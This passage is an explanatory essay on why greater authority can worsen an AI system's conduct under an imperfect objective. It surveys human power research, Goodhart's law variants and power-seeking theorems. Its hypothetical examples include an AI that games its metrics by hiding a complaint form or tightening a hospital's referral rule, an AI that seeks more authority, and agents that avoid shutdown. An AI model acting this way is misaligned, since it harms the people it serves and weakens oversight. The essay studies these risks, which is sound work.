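# Greater Power as Greater Optimization Pressure on an Imperfect AI Objective

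## The claim, and the human case it is compared with

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. One question in the field is whether giving an AI system more authority could make it behave worse, even if nothing inside it changes. The saying that power corrupts describes a person whose character changes once they hold power. The argument about AI can hold without any such change, as long as the system's aims differ, perhaps slightly, from what people want and it has more actions to choose from.

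Intent means the wishes of the people an AI acts for, including wishes they never wrote down. The objective is what the AI's choices actually aim at. Sometimes designers write the objective themselves, as a score the program has to raise. In a system that learns, much of the objective forms during training, when developers reward some outputs and penalise others, and the resulting tendencies may not match anything anyone wrote. Either way, the objective is usually a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in for intent. An AI that acts on a proxy has an imperfect objective.

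An AI's option set is all the actions it is able and permitted to take in a given situation, and its power is the size and reach of that set. Power therefore depends on both capability (what the AI can do) and authority (what people allow it to do).

Suppose a company has an AI system answer customer complaints. The company wants its customers' problems solved, but the system's objective is the share of complaints that stay closed for a week. While the system can only write replies, helping the customer is nearly the only way to keep a complaint closed, so the objective and the intent agree. If the company also lets the system manage the website, the system can keep complaints closed by making the complaint form hard to find. Hiding the form would have scored just as well before, but the system had no way to do it.

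Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores on the objective, whether through better search, more options or more repetition. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once somebody selects for it. In the law's extremal form, selection pushes the world into unusual states where the old link no longer holds. Value change means a change in what an agent aims at, not in what it can do. The claim is that an AI's conduct can get worse, judged against the intent behind its objective, without any value change.

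### What power does to people

Lord Acton remarked more than a century ago that power tends to corrupt, but experiments on the idea came much later. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 students supervise workers on a simulated task. Half could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer the worker, while the other half could only talk to their workers. According to MacLellan (2013) in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, the supervisors with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in 16 percent of them, while the others relied on it every time. Supervisors with powers also rated their workers lower and gave them less credit for their own motivation. Thirty-five percent of them wanted to meet the worker for coffee, compared with 79 percent of those without powers.

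Having more options is enough to explain the persuasion figure, since a supervisor who can dock pay will sometimes do that instead of persuading. It explains the low ratings and the missing coffees less well. Those look more like a change in how the supervisors saw the people below them.

The approach/inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003, came to dominate the field. In their account, power brings rewards and freedom, which activate a tendency to approach. Powerful people therefore attend to rewards, feel good, judge quickly and act without much restraint. People without power face threats and constraint, so they watch for danger, think carefully and hold back.

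Losing restraint can make people's behaviour better or worse, depending on what was being restrained. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful went with more self-interested behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one. This seemed to be because the feeling of power lowered moral awareness in the first group and raised it in the second. Tyler Sabey, a management scholar at Arizona State University, similarly compares power to caffeine in *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, saying that it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there".

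Many of these experiments ask people to remember or imagine having power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave leaders real control over other people's money. They took their definition of power from *Interpersonal Power*, a review by Sturm and Antonakis (2014). On that definition, leaders have more power when they have more followers and more options, so this is the closest human experiment to an AI with a widening option set. Sturm and Antonakis also call the effects of power "at times" paradoxical, since power usually breeds a sense of entitlement but does not always lead to harm.

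Their model of a leader is simple enough to write down. The leader picks a number x between zero and some maximum. Each unit of x adds l to the leader's pay and takes f from the followers' joint pay, where f is larger than l, so the group as a whole loses (in the games, followers lost 6 for every 5 that the leader gained). A social norm accepts x up to a level n. Beyond n the leader bears a psychological cost c(p) for each further unit, and this cost depends on the leader's power p. With L as the leader's starting money, the leader's utility is

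U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

A leader stops at the norm if c(p) is larger than l and goes to the maximum if it is smaller. Bendahan and colleagues assume that c(p) falls as power grows, meaning that power changes the leader by dulling the discomfort of breaking a norm. But the same equation also yields worse conduct without any change in the leader. If a leader's c is already below l and stays fixed, the leader takes more when the maximum rises, and the followers lose more than the leader gains.

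In their first study, with 478 participants, both the number of followers and the range of choices independently predicted how far leaders enriched themselves at the group's expense. The result for choices is consistent with both explanations. A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time and found that corruption was highest among those with both high power and high baseline testosterone. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This seems to conflict with what DeCelles and colleagues found about moral identity, though moral identity and honesty as a personality trait are different measures.

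### How well the findings hold up

The largest test of the broad theory found it well supported. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Sabey, pooled 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples and 269,534 participants. Power was more strongly linked with approach than with inhibition, and its indirect effects on behaviour occurred largely through emotion.

A pooled average can still inherit the faults of the studies in it, and some individual findings have replicated poorly. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who felt powerful were worse at taking another person's point of view. In one task, they more often drew a letter E on their forehead so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, the entry for that paper in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt, from the Many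 Labs 3 project of 2016, which failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again in person and online and found an overall odds ratio of 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1, which means no effect, is well inside that interval.

Other results have shrunk or vanished in the same way. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* had 295 participants, compared with 113 in the original experiment. It did not reproduce the effects on approach behaviour, and it reproduced those on stereotyping only in part and at a much smaller size. Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, ran three studies with preregistered hypotheses and methods. In two of them, the standard techniques for making people feel powerful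 failed to do so. In the third, a modified technique worked, but the feeling of power showed no link with concern for reputation. MacLellan's own replication of Kipnis had only seven participants, so little follows from it. It reports almost no use of formal powers, but also that every participant who had such powers offered a pay rise.

The average effect of power on kindness is mostly close to zero. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, sorted about a hundred effects by the circumstances of each experiment and found that it mattered a good deal whether other people could see the behaviour and what kind of appeal prompted it. Powerful participants were more generous than powerless ones by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see the behaviour, and less generous by 0.37 when nobody could, though the confidence interval for the second estimate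 just includes zero. When an appeal stressed what the giver would gain, powerful participants were more generous by 0.72; when it stressed the good of others, power made almost no difference. A field experiment, however, gave Acton's remark more support. Researchers had 108 managers do an exercise that made them feel powerful on half of ten workdays, compared those days with the rest, and described the results on LSE's blog as largely in line with the remark.

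Most of these failures concern power that people recalled or imagined. Such exercises can test whether feeling powerful alters a person, but not what happens when the person's options widen, because they leave those options unchanged. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 261 effect sizes and found that felt power explains behaviour better than actual power does. Actual power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also had a direct effect towards inhibition, so holding office may make some people more careful.

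### Four explanations of worse conduct in office

If an official behaves worse after a promotion, one explanation is that holding office changed the official's values, either what they want or how much they care about harm to others. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, found something like this in a game with real money, where power over more followers lowered leaders' principled moral reasoning.

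The official may instead want the same things as before but see the world less accurately. The LessWrong post *notes on the psychology of power* quotes five studies on "illusions of alliance", in which powerful people wrongly assumed that others were on their side. Those who held the illusion got fewer resources and lost their power. Flattery also contributes. In *Does power corrupt?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that people around the powerful want favours and want to stay in their good graces, which distorts what the powerful hear.

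A third possibility is that power did not change the official, and the promotion process picked a bad candidate. Cotra suspects that this pattern is the more robust one in the real world. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who she says changed very little when he became a billionaire. She adds that a good person should respond to the two patterns in almost opposite ways, avoiding power if it corrupts but seeking it if corrupt people tend to gain it, to make up for them. A reader replied that selection should worry well-meaning people as well, because they do not know themselves perfectly. If someone sees a 10 percent chance that he would use power for evil, and the evil version of him is four times as likely to get power, the chance that he is evil, given that he got it, is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent. If the evil version is nine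 times as likely to get power, the chance is 50 percent.

The remaining explanation is that the official gained more options. A clerk who has no contracts to award can't take a bribe for one, but could after being promoted to head of procurement, even with the same beliefs and desires. This explains at least part of Kipnis's figure for persuasion.

These explanations can all be true of the same person, and they are hard to tell apart by observation alone. In field data, people who were corrupt from the start and sought power look the same as people whom power corrupted, so Bendahan and colleagues assigned the leader role themselves.

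The saying that power corrupts usually means that power changes the values of whoever holds it. In an old exchange on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, two participants debated whether this would also be true of machines. One had heard that a general AI would hold more power than any despot in history, and argued that if so, humanity was doomed. This participant thought that power probably corrupts more than just humans, and that an AI might resist it but was unlikely to. The other replied that only some minds have a tendency to become corrupt in power. Evolution explains why humans have it and gives reason to expect it in creatures with a similar evolutionary history, but little reason to expect it in a mind with a completely different origin. This participant ended by asking what would make a human-designed AI vulnerable to it.

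The reply makes a good case about value change, but it doesn't address the case of the procurement clerk. An AI that has no human appetite for status, and that flattery can't change, still has more options to choose from when people give it more power.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that more power could worsen an AI's conduct by this route runs as follows.

1. The AI's objective differs from intent, at least slightly.
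2. More power adds outcomes that the AI can reach.
3. Some of the added outcomes score higher on the objective than anything the AI could reach before, and lower on intent than what it used to do.
4. The AI finds such outcomes and chooses them.
5. Nothing stops it: no person, rule or mechanism blocks the choice or undoes it in time.

Therefore the AI's conduct gets worse by the standard of intent, while its objective stays what it was.

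In the complaints example, the gap in premise 1 is between solving a problem and keeping a complaint closed. Premise 2 holds because the system controls the website. Premise 3 holds because hiding the form keeps complaints closed more reliably than helping customers does, and leaves customers worse off. Premise 4 requires the system to think of hiding the form and prefer that to writing helpful replies. Premise 5 requires that nobody at the company notices, or that nobody notices until the customers have left.

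The first premise concerns how well people specified or trained the objective, and the third concerns what the new outcomes include. The fourth depends on the AI's skill and how hard it pursues a higher score, and the fifth concerns the people and institutions around it. None of these premises requires the AI to have false beliefs. An AI that understood the website and its users accurately would find the hidden form sooner than a confused one. The premises also don't require a bad character waiting for its chance, as the selection story about human leaders does, because the first premise holds whether the objective is badly wrong or very nearly right.

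## Power as a wider set of options

Part of this argument is simple mathematics. The AI has a set of options, A. Its objective gives each option a score, U, and the AI takes the option with the highest score. The people it acts for value each option at V, which represents their intent. Giving the AI more power expands its option set to A', which contains everything in A and some new options.

The AI can still choose the option it chose before, so the highest U in A' is at least as high as the highest U in A. More power therefore never makes the AI do worse by its own objective, as long as it finds its best option.

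The effect on V depends on whether U and V rank the options in the same order. If they do, the option that is best on U is also best on V. The highest V in A' can't be lower than the highest V in A, so people can't lose from the extra power either. U and V don't have to be equal. One could be measured in days and the other in lives saved.

Suppose instead that U and V disagree about a single pair of options, where y scores higher than x on U but people prefer x. An AI that has only x takes x, but if it gains y as well, it takes y and leaves people worse off. So if an objective ranks even one pair of options in the opposite order from what people intend, some increase in power makes the outcome worse. When the AI gains one new option, V falls if that option beats the old choice on U and is worse on V. When it gains several, the same test applies to the new option with the highest U.

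This proves that an AI's conduct can get worse without any change in its values, but it doesn't prove that harmful high-scoring options exist in a particular job, or that they are common. V also doesn't have to keep falling, because a later increase in power might add an option that scores higher still and that people like best.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives one example where extra options hurt and one where they help. In the harmful case, five actions are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates are typically off by about $2. Five other actions each lose $20, and their estimates are typically off by about $100. An agent limited to the five good actions gains $10 whichever it picks. An agent with all ten picks a bad one about nine times in ten, because with errors that large, at least one bad action nearly always looks very valuable.

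In the other case, which Arbital credits to Scott Garrabrant, the measure and the goal are positively correlated and follow a joint bell curve. If the correlation is r, an option that scores y standard deviations above the mean on the measure is expected to be r·y standard deviations above the mean on the goal. More options from the same distribution raise the best available y, so they also raise the expected benefit, but by a smaller amount. According to the entry, nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which selecting on a proxy goes wrong.

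### An invented example: hospital waiting times

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to cut the average wait for an appointment and gives it authority in three steps. The numbers are invented. The benefit to patients is in arbitrary units, with zero as the level before the AI was involved.

| Level | What the AI may do | What it chooses | Average wait | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reorder appointments | Reorders appointments | 32 days | +3 |
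| 2 | Also move staff | Moves staff to busy clinics | 24 days | +6 |
| 3 | Also change the referral rule | Tightens the rule, so fewer patients count as waiting | 6 days | −12 |

At every level, the AI chooses the option with the shortest average wait. At level 3 it could still move staff, which would help patients most, but it chooses another option because that cuts the average wait to 6 days instead of 24. The benefit to patients goes from +3 to +6 to −12, yet inspecting the AI's objective before and after would show no difference. The results at the first two levels also seem to justify granting the third, because waits fell and patients benefited each time.

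Small changes to the numbers can change what the AI does. If tightening the rule cut the average wait only to 25 days, the AI would leave the rule alone, however bad the change would be for patients. If level 3 also allowed evening clinics, and those cut the wait to 5 days with a benefit of +9, the AI would open evening clinics. Harmful options, however many there are, do no damage through this mechanism if a good option scores higher than all of them.

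### Where optimization pressure comes from

Optimization pressure can come from better search as well as wider authority. A real AI overlooks some of its options, so the proof applies to the options it considers. Suppose the hospital had given the AI control of the referral rule from the start, but the AI's planning software never considered changing it. The AI would move staff, and patients would gain 6. If a software update then made the AI search more widely, it would find the rule change and patients would lose 12, even though nobody had given it new authority.

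Repetition adds pressure even if the options and the quality of the search stay the same. If each planning run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of considering the referral rule, the chance that at least one run considers it is 63 percent after 1,000 runs and 95 percent after 3,000. One discovery is enough if the software keeps whatever lowered the wait. Experimenters deliberately create this kind of pressure when they have a model produce many answers and keep the one that scores best.

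Scale can also increase the loss without any stronger selection. If fifty hospitals use the same AI and it makes the same choice in all of them, the total loss is 600 units instead of 12, even though each choice is no more extreme than before.

### Counting optimization in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to put a number on how strongly a process optimizes. It requires a ranking of the outcomes by the agent's preferences and a way to measure what share of all possible outcomes a group of them makes up. For a finite set, counting will do. The formula is

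bits = −log2(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes has achieved 2 bits of optimization, because two in eight outcomes are at least that good. Getting the best of the eight is 3 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Bits add across independent problems, so an agent that achieves 3 bits in each of two unconnected hospitals has achieved 6 in total.

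When an AI gains new options, this measure can rise by the same amount whether or not the AI ends up with a better outcome. Suppose an AI gets the best of eight outcomes, and then eight more become possible. If all the new ones are worse by its objective, it carries on as before, but its score rises from 3 bits to 4 because it now gets the best of sixteen. If one of the new outcomes is far better by its objective and the AI takes it, the score also rises to 4 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the figure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space and ignored how many trials the optimizer had needed.

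A fixed baseline solves part of this problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, uses a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Suppose, again with invented odds, that the hospital by itself had a 1 in 16 chance of getting the wait down to 24 days and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting it down to 6. Level 2 would then be worth 4 bits and level 3 would be worth 10, and the useless options would no longer inflate the score. But somebody has to choose the default distribution, and a reader of the review argued that this choice is most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a score can depend more on where the agent is than on what it can do.

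The measure also ignores the size of an improvement. The second best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The review's attempted fix uses how much the agent values each outcome relative to the worst one. This fails because adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push the score arbitrarily close to zero.

More basically, the bits in the hospital example measure how strongly the AI optimized U and leave out V. Ten bits of progress towards shorter waits could leave patients better or worse off.

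### Capability and authority

An early reader asked Yudkowsky how his measure differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve things that would otherwise be unlikely. He replied that he saw intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains, not simply as bits. The question still matters here because a high score can come from cleverness, permission, or both.

Capability and authority can exist separately. A chess program can be much better than any human player and have no authority over anything except its own moves. A hospital's backup script that runs with an administrator's password has the authority to delete every patient record, but all it can do is copy files at midnight.

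An option requires both capability and authority, so a gain in capability widens the option set most where people have already granted broad authority. If a capable AI replaces a backup script and keeps its password, the option set grows enormously, even though nobody granted new permissions. An organisation that reviews an AI's power only when it grants new permissions would miss this increase.

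Withholding permission for an action also does not always remove it from the AI's options. A written rule against changing the referral criteria removes that option only if the AI follows the rule or somebody enforces it. A technical barrier removes the option only until the AI is capable enough to get around it. A more capable AI may therefore be able to take actions that people thought they had ruled out.

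### Why an objective may favour gaining options

So far people have decided how much power the AI gets, but an AI's own actions can also widen its option set. The proof at the start of this section applies here. If an action widens A to A' without itself lowering U, the best U the AI can reach afterwards is at least as high as before. At level 2, the hospital AI could message the director to ask for control of the referral rule. If the director agreed, the average wait could fall from 24 days to 6, so the AI's objective gives it a reason to send the message.

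An AI with a perfect objective would often seek more options too, since it could help patients more with evening clinics than without them. Seeking options is therefore not a sign of a bad objective. It is dangerous when the objective is imperfect, because the AI then has reason to seek exactly those options that let it satisfy the objective without doing what its designers intended.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied this in a general form. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical worlds where an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function is a list of how much each state pays. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions:

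POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent waits. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward in the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

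If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1), so each extra state adds less than the one before, and ten states give a power of about 0.91.

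If an agent can either switch itself off for good or go through a door to one of two rooms and stay there, there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Switching off is best in two of them, and going through the door is best in four. With 99 rooms behind the door, switching off would be best in only one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under certain conditions on the environment, if the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards. In Pac-Man, a dead player is stuck on the "game over" screen while a living one can still reach thousands of other situations, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

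"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges several limits to its results. The proofs cover agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe, and trained systems rarely act optimally in complicated ones. In some environments, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. "Most" also refers to a count of the ways to rearrange rewards among states, whereas designers usually try to pick a good reward function. The paper has no formal account yet of when seeking power in its sense takes power from others, although it conjectures that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

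### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems like these give little support to the fear that AI will take power from humanity. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would actually pursue it, and, most strongly, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues show that keeping options open tends to be optimal, which is much weaker than the third claim. Their results are compatible with an agent gaining power to save the whales.

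Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to counting rearrangements of an agent's values to predict what it will do. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and no other state at more than 2. It will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown, because it acts on the values it has. His 2024 paper gives the example of a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values of these actions favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

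He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents safe, provided the agents would actually enter. But a sophisticated agent might instead notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, we could predict little about its behavior from the number of states, and the original conclusion about shutdown depended on that number.

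## Why a proxy that works in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones

In the hospital example, patients lost out because a harmful option happened to have the highest score. Whether extra power tends to make such options available depends on why the proxy diverges from what people intend. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

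In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so whoever picks the highest score also tends to pick a large error. The extremal form arises when selection leads to unusual states. In the causal form, acting on the proxy changes its relation to the goal. For instance, a teacher who alters test marks raises the scores without anyone learning more. In the adversarial form, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. The usual example is a story, perhaps untrue, that the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

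The forms often occur together. When the hospital's AI tightens the referral rule, it changes the measure without treating anyone, which is the causal form. The hospital could also call this adversarial, because the AI aims at something other than what the hospital wants. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a LessWrong post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The regressional form should still be considered separately, because by itself it often does no harm as power grows.

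### Random error and the optimizer's curse

Garrabrant's case from the last section, in which measure and goal follow a joint bell curve, is an example of the regressional form. Suppose every option has a true value V and an error E, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The AI sees only the score, U = V + E, and picks the option with the highest score. Since V and E vary equally, on average half of any high score is true value and half is error.

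With 10 options, the winner has an expected score of about 2.18 and an expected true value of about 1.09. With 1,000 options, these rise to 4.58 and 2.29. People who trusted the scores would be disappointed both times, and more so with 1,000 options, but the expected true value also roughly doubles. An AI that could see V directly would get expected true values of 1.54 and 3.24.

Smith and Winkler named this kind of disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision maker who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. This pattern still held in Smith and Winkler's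 2007 correction, which replaced some figures affected by an error in their simulation.

Their remedy is to use Bayesian statistics to discount each estimate according to how uncertain it is and how good such options usually are. In the example with 1,000 options, this halves every score. People are no longer disappointed on average, but the AI still picks the same option, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order.

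The discount can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. In Arbital's example from the last section, the five losing actions had much larger errors than the five good ones, so an agent that knew this could avoid the losing actions by discounting them heavily. However, Arbital points out that this remedy assumes the agent's prior expectations and uncertainty estimates are correct. If either contains a large mistake somewhere, a search over enough options is likely to find it.

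### Proxies that fail at the extremes

A proxy can also be nearly perfect in ordinary conditions but fail systematically outside them. Suppose the proxy is x, the true benefit is x − x²/20, and the AI raises x as far as its power allows.

| Highest x the AI can reach | True benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 40 | −40 |

In this example, which has no random error, the benefit falls short of the proxy by at most 5 percent for x up to 1. If all past values of x were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between proxy and benefit would be 0.9999, and the proxy would have ranked every pair of options correctly. The benefit peaks at x = 10. An AI that can reach 20 leaves people no better off than if it had done nothing, and an AI that can reach 40 leaves them far worse off.

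Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes of extremal failure. One is a model that is too simple to hold outside the range in which people observed the system. Someone who had only seen values of x up to 1 might conclude that the benefit equals x, because its x² term is too small to notice in that range. The same error can occur when a machine learning program fits a low-degree polynomial to data in which the higher powers of x hardly matter. Selecting for high scores then moves the system into a range where those powers matter a great deal. The true relation is the same in both ranges, so better data or a richer model could in principle have revealed it.

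The other cause is a change of regime, in which the relation itself changes beyond some point. People can then learn the correct relation for the range they observed and still be wrong beyond it. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the atmosphere nearest the ground. Faulty measurement can have a similar effect. If a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, the relation between its readings and storm damage changes at the top of its range.

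The best-known illustration comes from *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the taxonomy. Height helps in basketball, so a tall person is usually a better choice of player than a short one. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and would have struggled to play. Ordinary data may give no warning of such cases because, according to the announcement, extremely high scores are so rare in nature that they can all lead to bad outcomes while hardly affecting the correlation between the proxy and the goal.

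### How scale changes the relation

The causal form is closely tied to power, because the same action can have different effects at different scales. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. A few windmills barely affect the wind, but many in one area can slow it enough to invalidate the model.

Similarly, in a market, a small buyer can treat the price as fixed, but a dominant buyer changes it. In an invented example, a share trades at $10 and is really worth $12, and every 100,000 shares a fund buys push the price up by $1. If the fund buys 1,000 shares, it pays almost exactly $10 for each and gains about $2 on each. If it buys 200,000, it pays $11 on average and makes $200,000, the most it can make. At 400,000 shares it pays $12 on average and makes nothing, and at 800,000 it loses $1.6 million. This is the same curve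 as in the table above, with 20,000 shares for each unit of x.

A fund that aims at profit and knows how its buying affects the price stops at 200,000 shares. If the managers' bonus instead depends on the number of shares they buy times the $2 margin at the opening price, they will keep buying as long as they have money, even if they fully understand the effect on the price. Knowing about the effect prevents the loss only if the objective includes that effect.

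El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommendation system with the same problem. Their simulated user's tastes drifted towards whatever the system had already recommended, and the measure for choosing between algorithms underestimated this drift. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best candidate scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems. But the drift occurs only because the system influences its user. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, expect such feedback to intensify as AI systems gain influence over the world.

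### Light and heavy tails

Random error was harmless in the example with 1,000 options, but that result depended on how rare very large errors were. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 in 100 of the values that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. In a power law where the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x², 64 percent of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 64 percent of the values above 400 are also above 500. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed if it doesn't.

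Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, studied what this does to selection. As before, the score is the true value V plus an independent error, which they call X. If both have light tails like the normal distribution's, a very high score usually comes from a fairly high value and a fairly high error together, because an extreme value of either one alone would be much rarer. If both have heavy tails, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one of them. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, it is nearly always the error, and Thomas and Kwa prove that

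E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

This means that if people accept only options that score at least t, and keep raising t, the expected value of the accepted options approaches the average for all options. In Thomas and Kwa's example, mild selection helps, but stronger selection undoes the gain. By contrast, if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as t rises.

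Thomas and Kwa call the bad case "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that an AI company might even find it reassuring. The reply was that selecting on the proxy can't do worse than choosing at random if error and value are independent. But for a very capable AI, a random outcome might be a catastrophe.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what ever stronger selection does under several kinds of error.

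| Error and goal | Expected goal as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Normal error, normal goal | Keeps rising |
| Exponential error, goal between 0 and 1 | Rises, then levels off |
| Power-law error, goal between 0 and 1 | Rises, then falls back to the average for all options |
| Power-law error with a heavier tail for worse options | Eventually falls without limit |

With exponential error, further selection eventually becomes useless but does no damage, while with power-law error it gives a worse result than stopping earlier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for such thick-tailed errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14 percent. To select the top 1 percent safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995. An AI with a larger option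 set or a better search can select a share far smaller than 1 percent.

The last case in the table is different because the error depends on the goal. For every value of the goal, the errors average zero and have the same variance, but very large errors are more common among worse options. The highest scores therefore come increasingly from terrible options. (Some theorems about objectives that leave out part of what people value also predict unlimited losses.)

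Assuming independence makes proofs easier but is often unrealistic. One reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post found the assumption implausible because a proxy typically fails in situations unlike the usual ones, rather than by random amounts everywhere. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Thomas and Kwa accept that the assumption fails in practice. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, so both their values and their errors would vary more.

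Strong selection can fail even when all the errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on the true value, V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which V is a standard normal. Options with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other options have no error. A mediocre option can therefore get a very high score through a large error, while an outstanding option's score always equals its true value. Under strong selection, the winner is almost always mediocre. The paper puts the limit of the winner's expected value at 0. It works out at 1, because the highest scores come from options near the top of the mediocre range, but with either limit, selection eventually stops helping. If every option had the larger error, the best options would be scored less accurately, yet the winner's expected value would grow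 without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that dependence makes little difference in one case and a lot in another. In the first, the goal and the error follow a joint normal distribution, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. If people accept only scores above a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

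m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, this gives half the score, as in the example with 1,000 options. When the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is always positive, so stronger selection keeps raising the goal. The correlation between score and goal among the top options still shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, since selecting by a measure may still find the best options even if the measure can hardly distinguish between them.

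In the other case, the error has a power-law tail and tends to be larger when true value is lower. Very high scores then come mostly from options with almost no true value, and stronger selection drives true value to its minimum. Surprisingly, true value falls faster if the error's tail is lighter. Predicting the effect of stronger selection therefore requires knowing how error and true value are related, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

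### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

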